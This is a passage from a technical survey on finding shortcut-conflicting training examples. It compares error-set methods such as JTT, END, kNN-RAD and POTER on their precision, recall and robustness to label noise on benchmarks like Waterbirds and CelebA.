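These counts are reconstructed from rounded figures, so they could be off by an image or two. Exact shares would put 69 landbirds on water in the set instead of 68, and the rounding of 0.02 allows anything from 3 to 5 landbirds on land. The enrichment of 15.92 is 19.1 divided by a share rounded to 1.2, and the exact share would make it 16.4. These differences change recall and precision by no more than about a percentage point. The four shares add up to 99.9%, which is also reassuring.

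JTT's error set contained nearly all the waterbirds on land but only 37% of the landbirds on water, even though the ordinary model did about equally badly on the two groups in test images. More than half of the set was waterbirds on water, which do not conflict with the shortcut. Liu and colleagues suspect that these images are in the set because waterbirds are the rarer class.

### One error set, several scores

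These counts allow a comparison between JTT's set and the blur test on the same targets.

| Target | Images | JTT recall (reconstructed) | JTT precision (reconstructed) | Blur recall | Blur precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 87.5% | 19.1% | 69.6% | 8.4% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 37% | 26% | 70.7% | 28.1% |
| Both minority groups | 240 | 49% | 46% | 70.4% | 36.6% |
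| All waterbirds | 1,113 | 17% | 72% | 7% | 16% |

JTT does better on both measures when the target is the worst group. When the target is both minority groups, the blur test finds 52 more conflicting images than JTT (169 against 117), but it flags 462 images in total, and its false-flag rate is about twice as high (6.4% against 3.1%). The F1 scores for that target are nearly equal (0.48 and 0.47).

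The comparison is rough. Kumar used only one dataset and one random start, and did not run any published detection method under the same conditions. JTT's figures come from a network that Liu and colleagues tuned with group-labelled validation data, whereas the blur test used no group labels. The worst group is so small that each image changes recall by 1.8 points, and the gap between 87.5% and 69.6% is ten birds. Another random start could easily move either figure by several points.

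The gap in recall between the two minority groups is informative in itself. On Waterbirds, it is about one point for the blur test and about 50 points for JTT. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* uses a similar check. It compares recall on subgroups missing from the first labelled documents with recall on the subgroups those documents covered, because flagging more of everything raises both.

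On CelebA the choice of target matters even more. JTT's error set there has about 14,000 photographs, including 95% of the blond men. But the other conflicting group, women who are not blond, has 71,629 members, and with an enrichment of 0.01 only about 60 of them are in the set. Recall against both groups together is then about 2%. (The published rows for non-blond men and non-blond women may be the wrong way round, since the shares add up better if they trade places. Recall would then be 4.5%.)

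LaBonte and colleagues define the minority groups of a class as all those except its largest. Women slightly outnumber men among people who are not blond, so the minority there is non-blond men, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues chose. Recall is again between 2% and 5%. These low figures don't make the error set a bad one, because an ordinary model already classifies at least 95% of both non-blond groups correctly, and blond men are the ones who need help. Because the definitions differ, a recall figure for "the minority groups" of CelebA is useless unless it comes with a list of the groups. Giving recall for each group, along with the size of the set, lets readers work out the score for whatever target they have in mind.

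Some of the disagreement about JTT comes from which examples are counted as targets. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) counts every conflicting example and finds that JTT leaves many of them among the majority. It also finds that whether an example enters JTT's CelebA set depends more on hair colour than on gender. This fits the enrichments, since blond women make up about three quarters of the set. On Restricted ImageNet, where green leaves often appear with insects, JTT's minority recall was 82.6%, compared with 92.8% for the paper's own method, which clusters the network's outputs early in training. But without precision, we can't tell from these figures which method separates the groups better.

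The group labels can also be debatable. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, trained a classifier to infer the shortcut value of each image and examined its mistakes. On CelebA, 91.7% of the mistakes were women with short hair whom it classified as men. On Waterbirds, 71.3% were water scenes with a lot of land in them, such as trees or greenery. A blond woman with short hair counts as a false flag in any CelebA score, but she does contradict the shortcut if the network actually relies on long hair. Some apparent contamination of an error set may therefore be a mismatch between the group labels and what the network uses.

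### Sets that change during training

JTT's error set stays fixed, so it has one score for each target. Other methods keep choosing new examples. For example, CVaR DRO (distributionally robust optimisation of the conditional value at risk) minimises the average loss over the fraction α of examples whose loss is currently highest, so in effect it builds a new error set at every step.

Liu and colleagues tracked this changing set through training. On Waterbirds, where an α of 0.2 worked best, the worst group's share of the set varied between 1% and 10%, compared with a steady 19% for JTT. The 10% figure is hard to explain, because a fifth of the training data is 959 images, and the 56 waterbirds on land can make up at most 5.8% of that.

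Recall is the more informative measure here because the set is nearly four times as large as JTT's, large enough to contain every waterbird on land. At some points it contained as few as 20% of them, about as many as a random fifth of the training data would contain.

On CelebA the best α was 0.00852, which makes the set exactly as large as the group of blond men, so precision and recall are equal. Both were 13%. JTT's precision was lower, at 9.4%, but its set contained 94.7% of the blond men. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share fell steadily during training. Liu and colleagues conclude that this kind of method tends to concentrate on examples unrelated to the groups of interest. A single snapshot could easily have hidden the decline on MultiNLI, so a set that changes during training needs to be scored at several points.

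*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives every training example its own weight instead of flagging some of them. If the average weight over the whole dataset is 1, a group's mean weight can be read the same way as enrichment. On Waterbirds, the mean weights were 10.19 for waterbirds on land, 6.32 for landbirds on water, 1.87 for waterbirds on water and 0.31 for landbirds on land. The groups rank in the same order in JTT's set.

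Multiplying each mean by the group's share of the data shows that conflicting images got 36% of the total weight. JTT's second stage counts each flagged Waterbirds image 100 times and every other image once, which gives conflicting images 39% of the weight by the reconstruction above. Weights varied widely within the group of waterbirds on land, where the middle half ran from 0.91 to 16.07, so at least a quarter of these birds got less weight than the average training image.

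## Hard majority examples in the error set

More than half of JTT's Waterbirds error set consists of waterbirds on water, whose labels are correct and whose backgrounds point to the right answer. They are hard majority examples, meaning correctly labelled aligned examples that the identification model still gets wrong. An aligned example can be hard because its class is rare, because the task is difficult, because the shortcut is faint in that example, or because training stopped too early. These causes often occur together. (Wrong labels also put aligned examples in the error set, but they are a separate problem.)

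### Rare classes

CelebA has the clearest case. The shortcut there is gender, and blond women are an aligned group, yet Liu and colleagues found them in JTT's error set 5.42 times as often as in the training data. Blond people make up 15% of the photographs and blond men 0.9%, so blond women make up about 14%. Their share of the error set is therefore

$$5.42 \times 14.1\% \approx 76\%.$$

Blond men, the group the error set should capture, make up 9.4% of it. The set has about 14,000 photographs, including roughly 10,700 of the 23,000 blond women, or nearly half.

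Liu and colleagues suspect that the rarity of the blond label is responsible, and the group sizes support this. The training data has about 23,000 blond women and 71,629 women who are not blond, so only 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men. Blond women count as aligned because women are much more likely than men to be blond, but most people of either gender are not blond. A model that used only gender would therefore make the fewest errors by predicting "not blond" for everyone, and its error set would contain all the blond people and no one else. About 86% of the examples in JTT's actual error set are blond.

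Waterbirds are also the rarer class in their dataset, but the background is a much stronger clue. Of the training images with water in the background, 85% show a waterbird, so a model that used only the background would classify waterbirds on water correctly. Only about 13% of those waterbirds are in JTT's error set. It therefore helps to check whether a model using only the shortcut would ever predict the rare class. If it wouldn't, the error set is likely to contain much of that class, whichever group the examples belong to.

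### Stopping too early

Rarity matters most early in training, when a network has learned that one answer is usually right but little about the exceptions. JTT's CelebA identification model trained for a single epoch, with a tenth of the ordinary model's learning rate and a much stronger penalty on large weights. It misclassified nearly half of the training images of blond women. The ordinary model misclassified 10.9% of the test images of blond women, so most of these images are not hard for a network trained for longer.

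Training for longer would remove many of these false flags, but it would also miss more blond men. Suppose the flagged examples were instead the ordinary model's errors on held-out data. At its test error rates, and with groups as large as those in the training data, that model would misclassify about 2,500 blond women and 730 blond men. Men would then be 23% of the flagged blond people, compared with 11% in JTT's set. But recall for blond men would fall from 95% to 53%, because the ordinary model has also learned to classify many of them correctly.

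### Difficult tasks

MultiNLI's three classes are about equally common, so class rarity can't explain its error set. The shortcut is that negation words suggest a contradiction. In "neutral" pairs, one sentence neither contradicts nor entails the other. Liu and colleagues report the enrichment and test accuracy of all six groups. The fraction of each group that was flagged is its enrichment multiplied by 30%, the error set's approximate share of the training data.

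| Group | Enrichment | Share flagged (derived) | Ordinary model's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, with negation | 2.2 | 67% | 67.9% |
| Contradiction, no negation | 1.35 | 41% | 77.0% |
| Entailment, with negation | 1.14 | 35% | 80.4% |
| Neutral, no negation | 1.07 | 33% | 81.8% |
| Entailment, no negation | 0.73 | 22% | 86.1% |
| Contradiction, with negation | 0.19 | 6% | 94.5% |

The enrichments range only from 0.19 to 2.2, compared with 0.02 to 15.9 on Waterbirds. This is partly because the error set contains 30% of the data, which limits any group's enrichment to about 3.3. But the set is that large because the identification model made so many errors of every kind.

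Neutral and entailed pairs that contain a negation, which wrongly suggests a contradiction, make up about 3% of the error set. Some of the other errors may also be due to the shortcut, because a model that relies on negation words will miss contradictions without them. But the shortcut can't explain why the model misclassified a third of the neutral pairs and a fifth of the entailed pairs that have no negation. It doesn't help distinguish these two classes, so the model has to do the real task, which is hard. Even the ordinary model misclassified 18% of these neutral pairs and 14% of these entailed pairs in testing.

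### Faint shortcuts

A shortcut may be strong across a dataset and still hard to see in some examples. In BFFHQ, gender helps a network predict a person's age only if the network can detect gender in the picture. Each of the five networks that Lee and colleagues compared relied mainly on a few signs of gender. The region that one network relied on most covered 98% of the lips and 4% of the hair, while another's covered 18% of the lips and 74% of the eyebrows. The first network might well misclassify a young woman whose hand covers her mouth, even though her gender is obvious from the rest of the picture.

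Corrupted CIFAR-10 allows a cleaner comparison because its two versions contain the same objects with different corruptions. The first uses corruptions such as snow, brightness, contrast and JPEG compression, while the second uses noise and blur and leaves one class uncorrupted. When 1% of examples were conflicting, the two-network method of Zhao and colleagues found nearly the same share of them in both versions (93.2% and 95.0%). Precision was 87.6% in the first and 97.3% in the second, which implies that the method wrongly flagged about 0.13% and 0.03% of aligned examples. Changing only the shortcut therefore changed the false-flag rate about fivefold. A likely reason is that a change of brightness or contrast is barely visible in some pictures, while noise and blur usually are easy to see.

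### The same filter on four datasets

Lee and colleagues also applied BiasEnsemble to four datasets with about 1% conflicting examples, using the same vote of five networks on each. They report how many examples of each kind remained after filtering. Those counts and the group sizes are enough to calculate the precision of the flagged set.

| Dataset | Conflicting examples flagged | Aligned examples flagged | Flagged counts (conflicting, aligned) | Implied precision |
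|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 98.6% | 0.04% | 484 and 22 | 96% |
| BFFHQ | 75.6% | 7.8% | 145 and 1,480 | 9% |
| Dogs & Cats | 90.5% | 11.4% | 72 and 916 | 7% |
| BAR | 48.6% | 1.6% | 7 and 28 | 19% |

(BAR's conflict share is really 0.8%. At exactly 1% the implied precision would be 23%.)

The low figures may not be the best an error set can do on photographs, because Lee and colleagues chose the strict 99% confidence threshold for cleaning training data. The comparison between datasets is more useful. Colour is easy to see in every Colored MNIST digit, and a filter built from five networks almost never flagged an aligned one. On photographs of faces and pets, the same filter flagged aligned examples hundreds of times as often. Precision on coloured digits is therefore a poor guide to precision on photographs.

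BAR looks like an exception, because the filter flagged few aligned photographs and also missed half of the conflicting ones. Because BAR is so small, Lee and colleagues started from a pretrained network there, but from random weights on the other three datasets. Pretraining probably helped the network recognise the actions themselves. A biased network that they trained for longer in the same setting correctly classified 69% of BAR's conflicting test photographs, compared with 36% on Dogs & Cats and 15% on Colored MNIST (whose test set also includes some aligned digits). A capable identification model makes fewer mistakes on both aligned and conflicting examples, so fewer false flags don't always mean that it has learned the shortcut.

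### Data with no shortcut

None of these signals depends on a shortcut being present. A low probability for the correct label means only that the example was difficult for the network. For example, the network that Zhao and colleagues trained on Corrupted CIFAR-10 without a shortcut still misclassified about a fifth of its test images. Those errors would form a large error set of images that are simply hard to recognise. By comparison, in the version with a strong shortcut, only 1% of the images conflict with it. A large error set is therefore not evidence that the data contain a shortcut.

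### Selecting within each class

Comparing each example only with others in its class keeps a rare class from filling the error set just because it is rare. Selecting the highest-loss examples within each class works this way, as does the distance rule that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025.

This does nothing about examples that are hard for other reasons. On MultiNLI, where no class is rare, the 2025 method reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.1%, barely above JTT's 72.6%. On CelebA the figures were 84.3% and 81.1%. These accuracies were measured after retraining, which the two methods do differently, so they are only indirect evidence about which examples each method selects. I expect the flagged examples to show the same pattern, but Li and colleagues do not report precision or recall for them.

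Selecting a fixed number per class has a further cost, because a class with no conflicting examples will still contribute its hardest ordinary ones.

### Requiring several models to agree

Agreement among networks helps when they make different mistakes. Lee and colleagues compared a single network with a vote of five, and also tried a stricter rule for keeping examples. The precisions below are again calculated from their figures and the group sizes.

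| An example is flagged by | BFFHQ: conflicting, aligned | BFFHQ precision | Dogs & Cats: conflicting, aligned | Dogs & Cats precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained alone | 75.5%, 15.5% | 4.7% | 88.0%, 14.1% | 5.8% |
| At least three of five | 75.6%, 7.8% | 8.9% | 90.5%, 11.4% | 7.3% |
| At least one of five | 97.7%, 42.5% | 2.3% | 99.0%, 42.2% | 2.3% |

The vote halved the false-flag rate on BFFHQ and almost eliminated it on Colored MNIST, but cut it by only a fifth on Dogs & Cats. So nearly all of a single network's false flags on Colored MNIST were specific to that network, while most of those on Dogs & Cats were shared by several networks. Adding more networks of the same kind won't remove the shared flags, because the same pictures are hard for all of them or they all stopped training at the same point.

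Lee and colleagues describe the rule in the last row as flagging an example only if all five networks do, but that would flag fewer examples than a majority vote, and their figures show far more. The figures fit a rule that leaves an example unflagged only if all five networks are confident about it. Even under that rule, their figures for BAR are inconsistent, because five networks that each flag about 3% of the aligned photographs could not flag 36% between them. Requiring all five networks to flag an example should give the most precise set, with some loss of recall, but these results do not measure that.

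The extra computation is modest, at 5,000 updates on top of a main training run of 50,000.

### Testing groupings across different representations

Networks that differ only in their random start may fail on the same examples, so some newer methods use evidence from networks trained in other ways. Li and colleagues argued in 2026 that errors and losses reflect label noise and the difficulty of the task as well as the effects of a shortcut. Their method, CHORD, uses other pretrained networks only to propose ways of splitting each class into typical and unusual examples. It then uses the original network's features to test whether an unusual example returns to its own class after the rescaling.

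The test should reject many examples that are merely hard. Reducing the influence of the background moves a gull in a forest back towards the other gulls, but it doesn't help with a blurred gull on the sea, which is hard because of the blur.

Li and colleagues formed groups from an ordinary model's errors on CelebA. Retraining directly on those groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 44.4%, slightly below the ordinary model's 47.2%. Using the errors only as a proposed split, and applying the rest of their method, raised it to 82.3%. Adding splits based on errors in other networks' features raised it to 84.5%. This addition also changes the features used for retraining, so better selection may not account for the whole gain.

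They tested the check more directly by adding a split from one other network and then corrupting it.

| Added split | Worst-group accuracy without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| As proposed | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Half of the unusual examples replaced | 84.4% | 85.1% |
| Entirely random | 77.1% | 83.4% |

The check makes no difference to a good split and repairs most of the damage from a random one, but it can't make up for mostly bad splits. When Li and colleagues replaced the splits from all six pretrained networks with random ones, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1% to 75.3%, below the 84.3% of the version that uses only the original network.

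CHORD needs suitable pretrained networks, which may not exist for specialised data, and it cannot recover a conflicting example that isn't an outlier in the original features. The computation takes seconds once the features are available. On MultiNLI, the hardest of the four main benchmarks, CHORD raised worst-group accuracy only from 73.1% to 75.3%. No precision or recall figures are available for CHORD or the 2025 method.

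Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, look for pairs of images that have different labels but very similar features in a pretrained network, instead of using model errors. They tested this on UrbanCars, a set of vehicle pictures with two shortcuts, the background and an object placed beside the vehicle. Of 16 million pairs with different labels, 18.1% shared at least one shortcut, compared with 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs.

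With a single shortcut, two images that share it but have different labels must be one aligned and one conflicting example. The pair alone isn't enough to tell which is which, so building an error set from pairs would take another step. Mertia and colleagues don't take that step because they use the pairs to adjust the features. They choose the similarity threshold separately for each dataset and don't report how many of the conflicting images appear in at least one selected pair.

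## Mislabelled examples in the error set

Besides hard majority examples, which are correctly labelled, the error set contains aligned examples with wrong labels. When conflicting examples are rare, these mislabelled examples can outnumber them even if the labelling error rate is low. *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) cites labelling error rates of up to 40% in hand-labelled image datasets.

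### Why a wrong label looks like a conflict

A model that relies on the background predicts "landbird" for any bird in a forest. A sparrow mislabelled "waterbird" therefore enters the error set, just as a correctly labelled gull would. A gull mislabelled "landbird" stays out because the prediction matches its label.

Suppose a task has two classes, the model always follows the shortcut, and labels are wrong with probability η in every group. Let π be the conflict share according to the true labels.

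| Example | Recorded label | Share of the data | In the error set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned (sparrow in a forest) | Landbird, correct | $(1-\pi)(1-\eta)$ | no |
| Aligned (sparrow in a forest) | Waterbird, wrong | $(1-\pi)\eta$ | yes |
| Conflicting (gull in a forest) | Waterbird, correct | $\pi(1-\eta)$ | yes |
| Conflicting (gull in a forest) | Landbird, wrong | $\pi\eta$ | no |

The error set contains every mislabelled aligned example and no mislabelled conflicting ones, so

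$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)}{\pi(1-\eta) + (1-\pi)\eta}, \qquad R = 1-\eta.$$

Precision is one half when η equals π, because there are then as many mislabelled aligned examples as correctly labelled conflicting ones. The table gives precision for other values of η and π.

| Conflict share (π) | η = 1% | η = 5% | η = 10% | η = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 50% | 32% | 11% |
| 1% | 50% | 16% | 8% | 2% |
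| 0.5% | 33% | 9% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

With 1% of labels wrong, recall is 99% in every row. When π is 0.1%, an error set can therefore include nearly all the conflicting examples and still consist mostly of labelling mistakes. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the numbers of conflicting and mislabelled examples grow in proportion.

With more than two classes, many mislabelled conflicting examples enter the error set as well. If a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes, it matches the shortcut's prediction with probability 1/(K − 1). With ten classes, eight in nine of these examples are therefore in the set, and upweighting them trains the second model to predict the wrong classes.

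Real identification models also learn some of the task, which lowers precision. A model that recognised every bird would classify a gull in a forest correctly, but its prediction for a mislabelled sparrow would not match the label. Its error set would contain only labelling mistakes.

### Wrong labels already in the benchmarks

The standard datasets contain wrong labels before anyone adds more. According to *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, one version of Colored MNIST has 25% wrong labels by design, and Waterbirds contains some mislabelled images. (This Colored MNIST has two colours and two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9.)

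These mistakes should do less damage than the formula suggests, because the labels were already wrong when the backgrounds and colours were chosen. Sagawa and colleagues matched backgrounds to the recorded labels, so a landbird wrongly recorded as a waterbird was usually placed on water. A model that relies on the background then predicts the recorded label, and the image stays out of the error set. The original procedure for this Colored MNIST likewise flips the label first and then picks a colour to match the flipped label. In both datasets, wrong labels should be about as common inside the error set as outside it.

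Mistakes by people who label finished photographs are more harmful, since the photographs already contain the shortcut. Researchers imitate these mistakes by flipping labels after the dataset is complete. Scoring an error set in such an experiment requires groups defined by the original labels. Under the flipped labels, a sparrow on land labelled "waterbird" would count as a waterbird on land, and its inclusion in the error set would be wrongly scored as a correct identification of a minority example.

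### What wrong labels do to training

Oh and colleagues flipped labels at random in Waterbirds and CelebA and measured worst-group accuracy. The last row shows their method, which selects examples by the network's uncertainty.

| Method | Waterbirds: 0% / 10% / 20% / 30% wrong | CelebA: 0% / 10% / 20% / 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.7 / 64.8 / 64.9 / 62.9 | 48.7 / 47.7 / 48.0 / 48.5 |
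| Learning from Failure | 71.0 / 71.0 / 72.6 / 66.0 | 78.8 / 8.0 / 2.7 / 5.2 |
| JTT | 84.6 / 56.5 / 6.0 / 2.7 | 82.2 / 74.8 / 24.5 / 15.1 |
| Uncertainty (END) | 82.8 / 84.2 / 83.2 / 81.8 | 82.6 / 79.7 / 81.1 / 77.8 |

At 10% label noise on Waterbirds, JTT does worse than ordinary training. At 30%, its average accuracy is 10.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the second network must have learned something systematically wrong. The weighting may explain this. In the idealised case with 10% noise, about 456 mislabelled aligned images would each count 100 times and the 4,100 correctly labelled ones once, so the mislabelled images would carry more than 90% of the weight on aligned images. In a two-dimensional toy dataset with 20% noise, Oh and colleagues found that JTT fitted the minority and completely ignored the majority.

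Wrong labels also make ordinary training rely more on the shortcut. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyse a linear classifier with far more features than training examples. It can memorise any example, but each one it memorises makes its weights larger, and gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. A classifier that uses the true features has to memorise the ηn mislabelled examples. One that uses the shortcut has to memorise everything in the idealised error set. The difference is

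$$n\left[\pi(1-\eta) + (1-\pi)\eta\right] - n\eta = n\pi(1-2\eta),$$

which for Waterbirds is 240 images with no noise, 192 with 10% and 96 with 30%. Their theorem contains the same term. If the true features need larger weights than the shortcut, and the gap exceeds the cost of memorising that many examples, the shortcut solution is the smaller one with high probability.

A model that relies on the shortcut is useful in one way for building an error set, because it keeps misclassifying the conflicting examples. But wrong labels can greatly reduce accuracy. With 10% of labels wrong, worst-group accuracy in Qiao and Low's experiments fell from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA. These experiments used group labels to balance the training, so accuracy started higher and could fall further than with the ordinary training in the table. Algorithms that resisted memorising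 wrong labels on Colored MNIST showed no consistent advantage on the real photographs.

### What still separates the two

A conflicting example, such as the gull in the forest, still has the true features of its class, here a gull's bill and plumage. The sparrow mislabelled "waterbird" has none of the features of a waterbird.

Jung and colleagues used this contrast in 2024 to explain two findings about self-influence, an established way of finding wrong labels. Its precision in finding conflicting examples was mostly below 25%, and it usually did better on an early, heavily biased network.

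Their remedy removes the difference between the two kinds of example. A network that hasn't yet learned what gulls look like can't tell the gull from the mislabelled sparrow, so both should score high. On data with many wrong labels, the early network would probably flag both kinds. A fully trained network should score mainly the mislabelled examples high, so comparing the two rankings might separate the two kinds.

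Influence scores can find wrong labels when there is no shortcut. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) trained a small network to tell handwritten fours from nines after relabelling 20% of the nines as fours. They scored each training image by how much it raised the loss on misclassified test images, which is a different measure from self-influence. One cut-off flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. With about 1,190 flipped labels among 11,791 images, these rates imply a precision of about 96%. On chest X-rays, the mislabelled images also tended to score higher.

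This may not hold for data with a shortcut. On Waterbirds, many of the misclassified test images would be waterbirds on land backgrounds, such as gulls in forests. A forest sparrow mislabelled "waterbird" weakens the link between forests and landbirds, so it could lower the loss on those test images and appear helpful.

### Flagging uncertain predictions

END (entropy-based debiasing), the method of Oh and colleagues, ignores the recorded label when it selects examples. With $p_c$ as the probability that the network gives to class $c$, it flags the examples with the highest entropy,

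$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

which is high when the network is unsure. A network should be confident that a sparrow in a forest is a landbird, whatever label someone gave it. For a gull in a forest, the bird and the background point to different answers, so the prediction should be less certain.

Oh and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with many two-valued features. Among the most uncertain examples, nearly all have features that are unusual for their true class, and the share of wrong labels is no higher than η. Among the examples with the highest loss, that share is higher than η.

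The idea requires a network that has learned part of the task. One that used only the background would be equally confident about the sparrow and the gull, and its entropy would be useless. The network must also not memorise the wrong labels. END's identification model therefore differs from JTT's in several ways:

- It uses the loss $2 - 2p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the recorded label. This loss can't exceed 2, so examples with wrong labels have less effect on training than under cross-entropy, which has no upper limit.
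- A penalty discourages overconfident predictions.
- Training adds random noise to the weight updates, and the final prediction is the average over several saved versions of the network.

The method sets the cut-off by fitting a gamma distribution to the entropies, and it flags the examples in the upper tail. The second network then trains on the full dataset with extra copies of the flagged examples.

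On Waterbirds with 30% noise, conflicting images made up as much as 30% of the set END flagged. If a model followed the shortcut perfectly, they would make up 11% of its errors at that noise level. Most of the images END flags are still not conflicting ones, but few of them seem to be mislabelled, and extra copies of a correctly labelled image do much less harm than extra copies of a mislabelled one. This probably explains why worst-group accuracy stayed above 80%.

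END was also tested on naturally occurring noise, in laboratory measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins. On one dataset, the worst group's mean squared error was 0.86 for ordinary training, 0.79 for END and 1.20 for a method that oversampled the examples with the largest errors. END's improvement over ordinary training is within the variation between runs.

### Correcting the labels first

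RAD (regularised annotation of domains) builds an error set with a linear classifier fitted to the features of an already trained network (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024, *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*). A strong ℓ1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, shrinks most weights to zero, leaving a few that are meant to be those for the shortcut. RAD then trains a second linear classifier, giving more weight to the examples the first one misclassified. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 83.5% with the ℓ1 penalty in the first stage and 68.4% with the more common penalty on squared weights.

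They designed RAD for noise in the annotations of the shortcut, such as a forest that someone has marked as water. If a fraction $p$ of these annotations are wrong, the share of examples that appear to conflict is

$$(1-p)\pi + p(1-\pi).$$

This is the size of the idealised error set, with $p$ in place of η, so imperfect group labels mix up the groups in the same way as imperfect class labels. RAD doesn't use group annotations, and on CelebA it did better than methods that use them once 10% of the annotations were wrong.

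The same group tested the effect of wrong class labels in a second paper, *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024). RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 91.2% to 19.5% at 30% noise. The accuracy of SELF, a method that retrains on the errors with the highest loss, fell from 92.8% to 7.6% at only 10% noise.

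RAD's first classifier was also tested with a noise-resistant loss. The error set still contained conflicting examples at every noise level, but it also contained more and more mislabelled majority examples as noise increased. A classifier that resists wrong labels doesn't learn to predict them, so the examples that carry them count as errors.

kNN-RAD corrects the labels before building the error set. Each example takes the majority label among its k nearest neighbours in the network's feature space, and RAD then runs as usual. If the network separates the classes well and labels are wrong at random, most neighbours of a mislabelled sparrow are correctly labelled landbirds. One round of voting removed most of the wrong labels at 20% noise. More noise requires a larger k, but if k is too large, small clusters can take on the labels of neighbouring ones.

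The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence than it looks. Stromberg and colleagues retrained on the validation images, half of which are conflicting, so a gull in a forest had plenty of similar neighbours. When such gulls are rare, their nearest neighbours may be forest landbirds, and the vote would then replace a correct label with a wrong one and remove the gull from the error set. (The balanced backgrounds may also explain why plain RAD failed so badly, since its first classifier had little reason to rely on the background.)

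### Comparing with a trusted set

POTER, from 2026, doesn't use errors or losses at all. It needs a reference set of validation images with reliable class and group labels. For each class, it computes the cheapest way to turn the distribution of training images into that of the reference images, where the cost of matching two images is the squared distance between their features. This is an optimal transport problem. Its solution gives each training image a value $f_i$ that measures how much the total cost would rise if that image counted for more. The image's weight is then proportional to

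$$e^{-f_i/\tau},$$

where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal.

When the reference set contains only conflicting images, an image showing a sparrow in a forest but labelled "waterbird" is compared with real waterbirds on land. The background is right but the bird is wrong, so the image matches poorly and gets a low weight. A gull in a forest matches in both bird and background. The features come from a network that has never trained on the task, so wrong labels can't distort them. For randomly flipped labels, the reference set contained equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images.

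The table compares worst-group accuracy under randomly flipped labels. Group DRO uses group labels to minimise the loss of the worst group, and AFR retrains a network's last layer with more weight on high-loss examples. The first row is from Stromberg and colleagues, whose features came from a network trained on correct labels. The other rows are from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, where the labels were noisy throughout training.

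| Method | Waterbirds: 0% / 10% / 20% / 30% wrong | CelebA: 0% / 10% / 20% / 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| kNN-RAD, clean features | 90.9 / 90.7 / 89.9 / 86.9 | 83.9 / 83.2 / 82.3 / 79.5 |
| kNN-RAD, noise throughout | 91.0 / 82.4 / 74.7 / 68.9 | 83.9 / 80.0 / 78.1 / 70.2 |
| POTER | 90.9 / 89.4 / 87.9 / 85.3 | 90.4 / 87.6 / 82.8 / 78.2 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 / 72.9 / 54.3 / 52.2 | 89.3 / 66.9 / 59.5 / 54.8 |
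| AFR | 88.3 / 58.7 / 61.2 / 52.9 | 80.9 / 69.4 / 67.7 / 58.8 |

kNN-RAD is about as robust as POTER when its features come from a network trained on clean labels. It loses much of that robustness when the network has also trained on wrong labels, which is the usual situation. On CivilComments at 30% noise, AFR, POTER and kNN-RAD all score about 63%, while Group DRO falls to 50.1%. AFR probably does well there because it weights the two classes equally, and the main imbalance is between toxic and harmless comments.

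### Noise concentrated in the minority groups

Labelling mistakes are often systematic. An annotator who glances at a gull in a forest may be misled by the background, as a network would be. The POTER experiments imitate this by flipping labels only in the two minority groups of Waterbirds and among the blond men of CelebA. At the highest rate, 60% of the labels in these groups are flipped, which is only 3% of all labels in Waterbirds and 0.5% in CelebA.

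| Wrong labels in the minority groups | Waterbirds: kNN-RAD | Waterbirds: POTER | CelebA: kNN-RAD | CelebA: POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1 | 90.0 | 79.4 | 90.6 |
| 20% | 77.5 | 89.0 | 76.9 | 88.0 |
| 30% | 72.6 | 86.4 | 73.3 | 87.6 |
| 40% | 52.9 | 84.8 | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| 50% | 17.9 | 82.4 | 73.0 | 87.2 |
| 60% | 7.5 | 78.3 | 63.7 | 84.8 |

Voting fails here because a gull in a forest has other gulls in forests among its neighbours, and many of those are now mislabelled too. Beyond 50%, the vote is more likely to make a correct label wrong than to fix a wrong one. POTER compares each image with reference images whose labels are still correct, so a gull labelled "landbird" gets a low weight and the correctly labelled gulls keep high ones.

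The published results for this test include no purely loss-based method, so we don't know how JTT, AFR or Group DRO would perform. The derivation suggests that JTT would fail differently than under random noise. A mislabelled conflicting example stays out of the error set because its label agrees with the shortcut, and no aligned example is mislabelled. In the idealised case, precision is therefore 100% and recall is 1 − η. At 60% noise, the error set would contain 96 of the 240 conflicting Waterbirds images, including about 22 of the 56 waterbirds on land. The other 144 would remain in the training data as evidence for the shortcut.

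POTER's advantage depends on having a reference set, though its labels need not be perfect. Flipping 30% of the reference labels while keeping the training labels correct lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 90.9% to 82.5%. About 60% of the reference images labelled "waterbird" were then landbirds, because landbirds are much more common. Accuracy stayed fairly high despite these errors, which suggests that some of it comes from other parts of the method, such as giving both classes equal total weight.

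## What happens as conflicting examples become rarer

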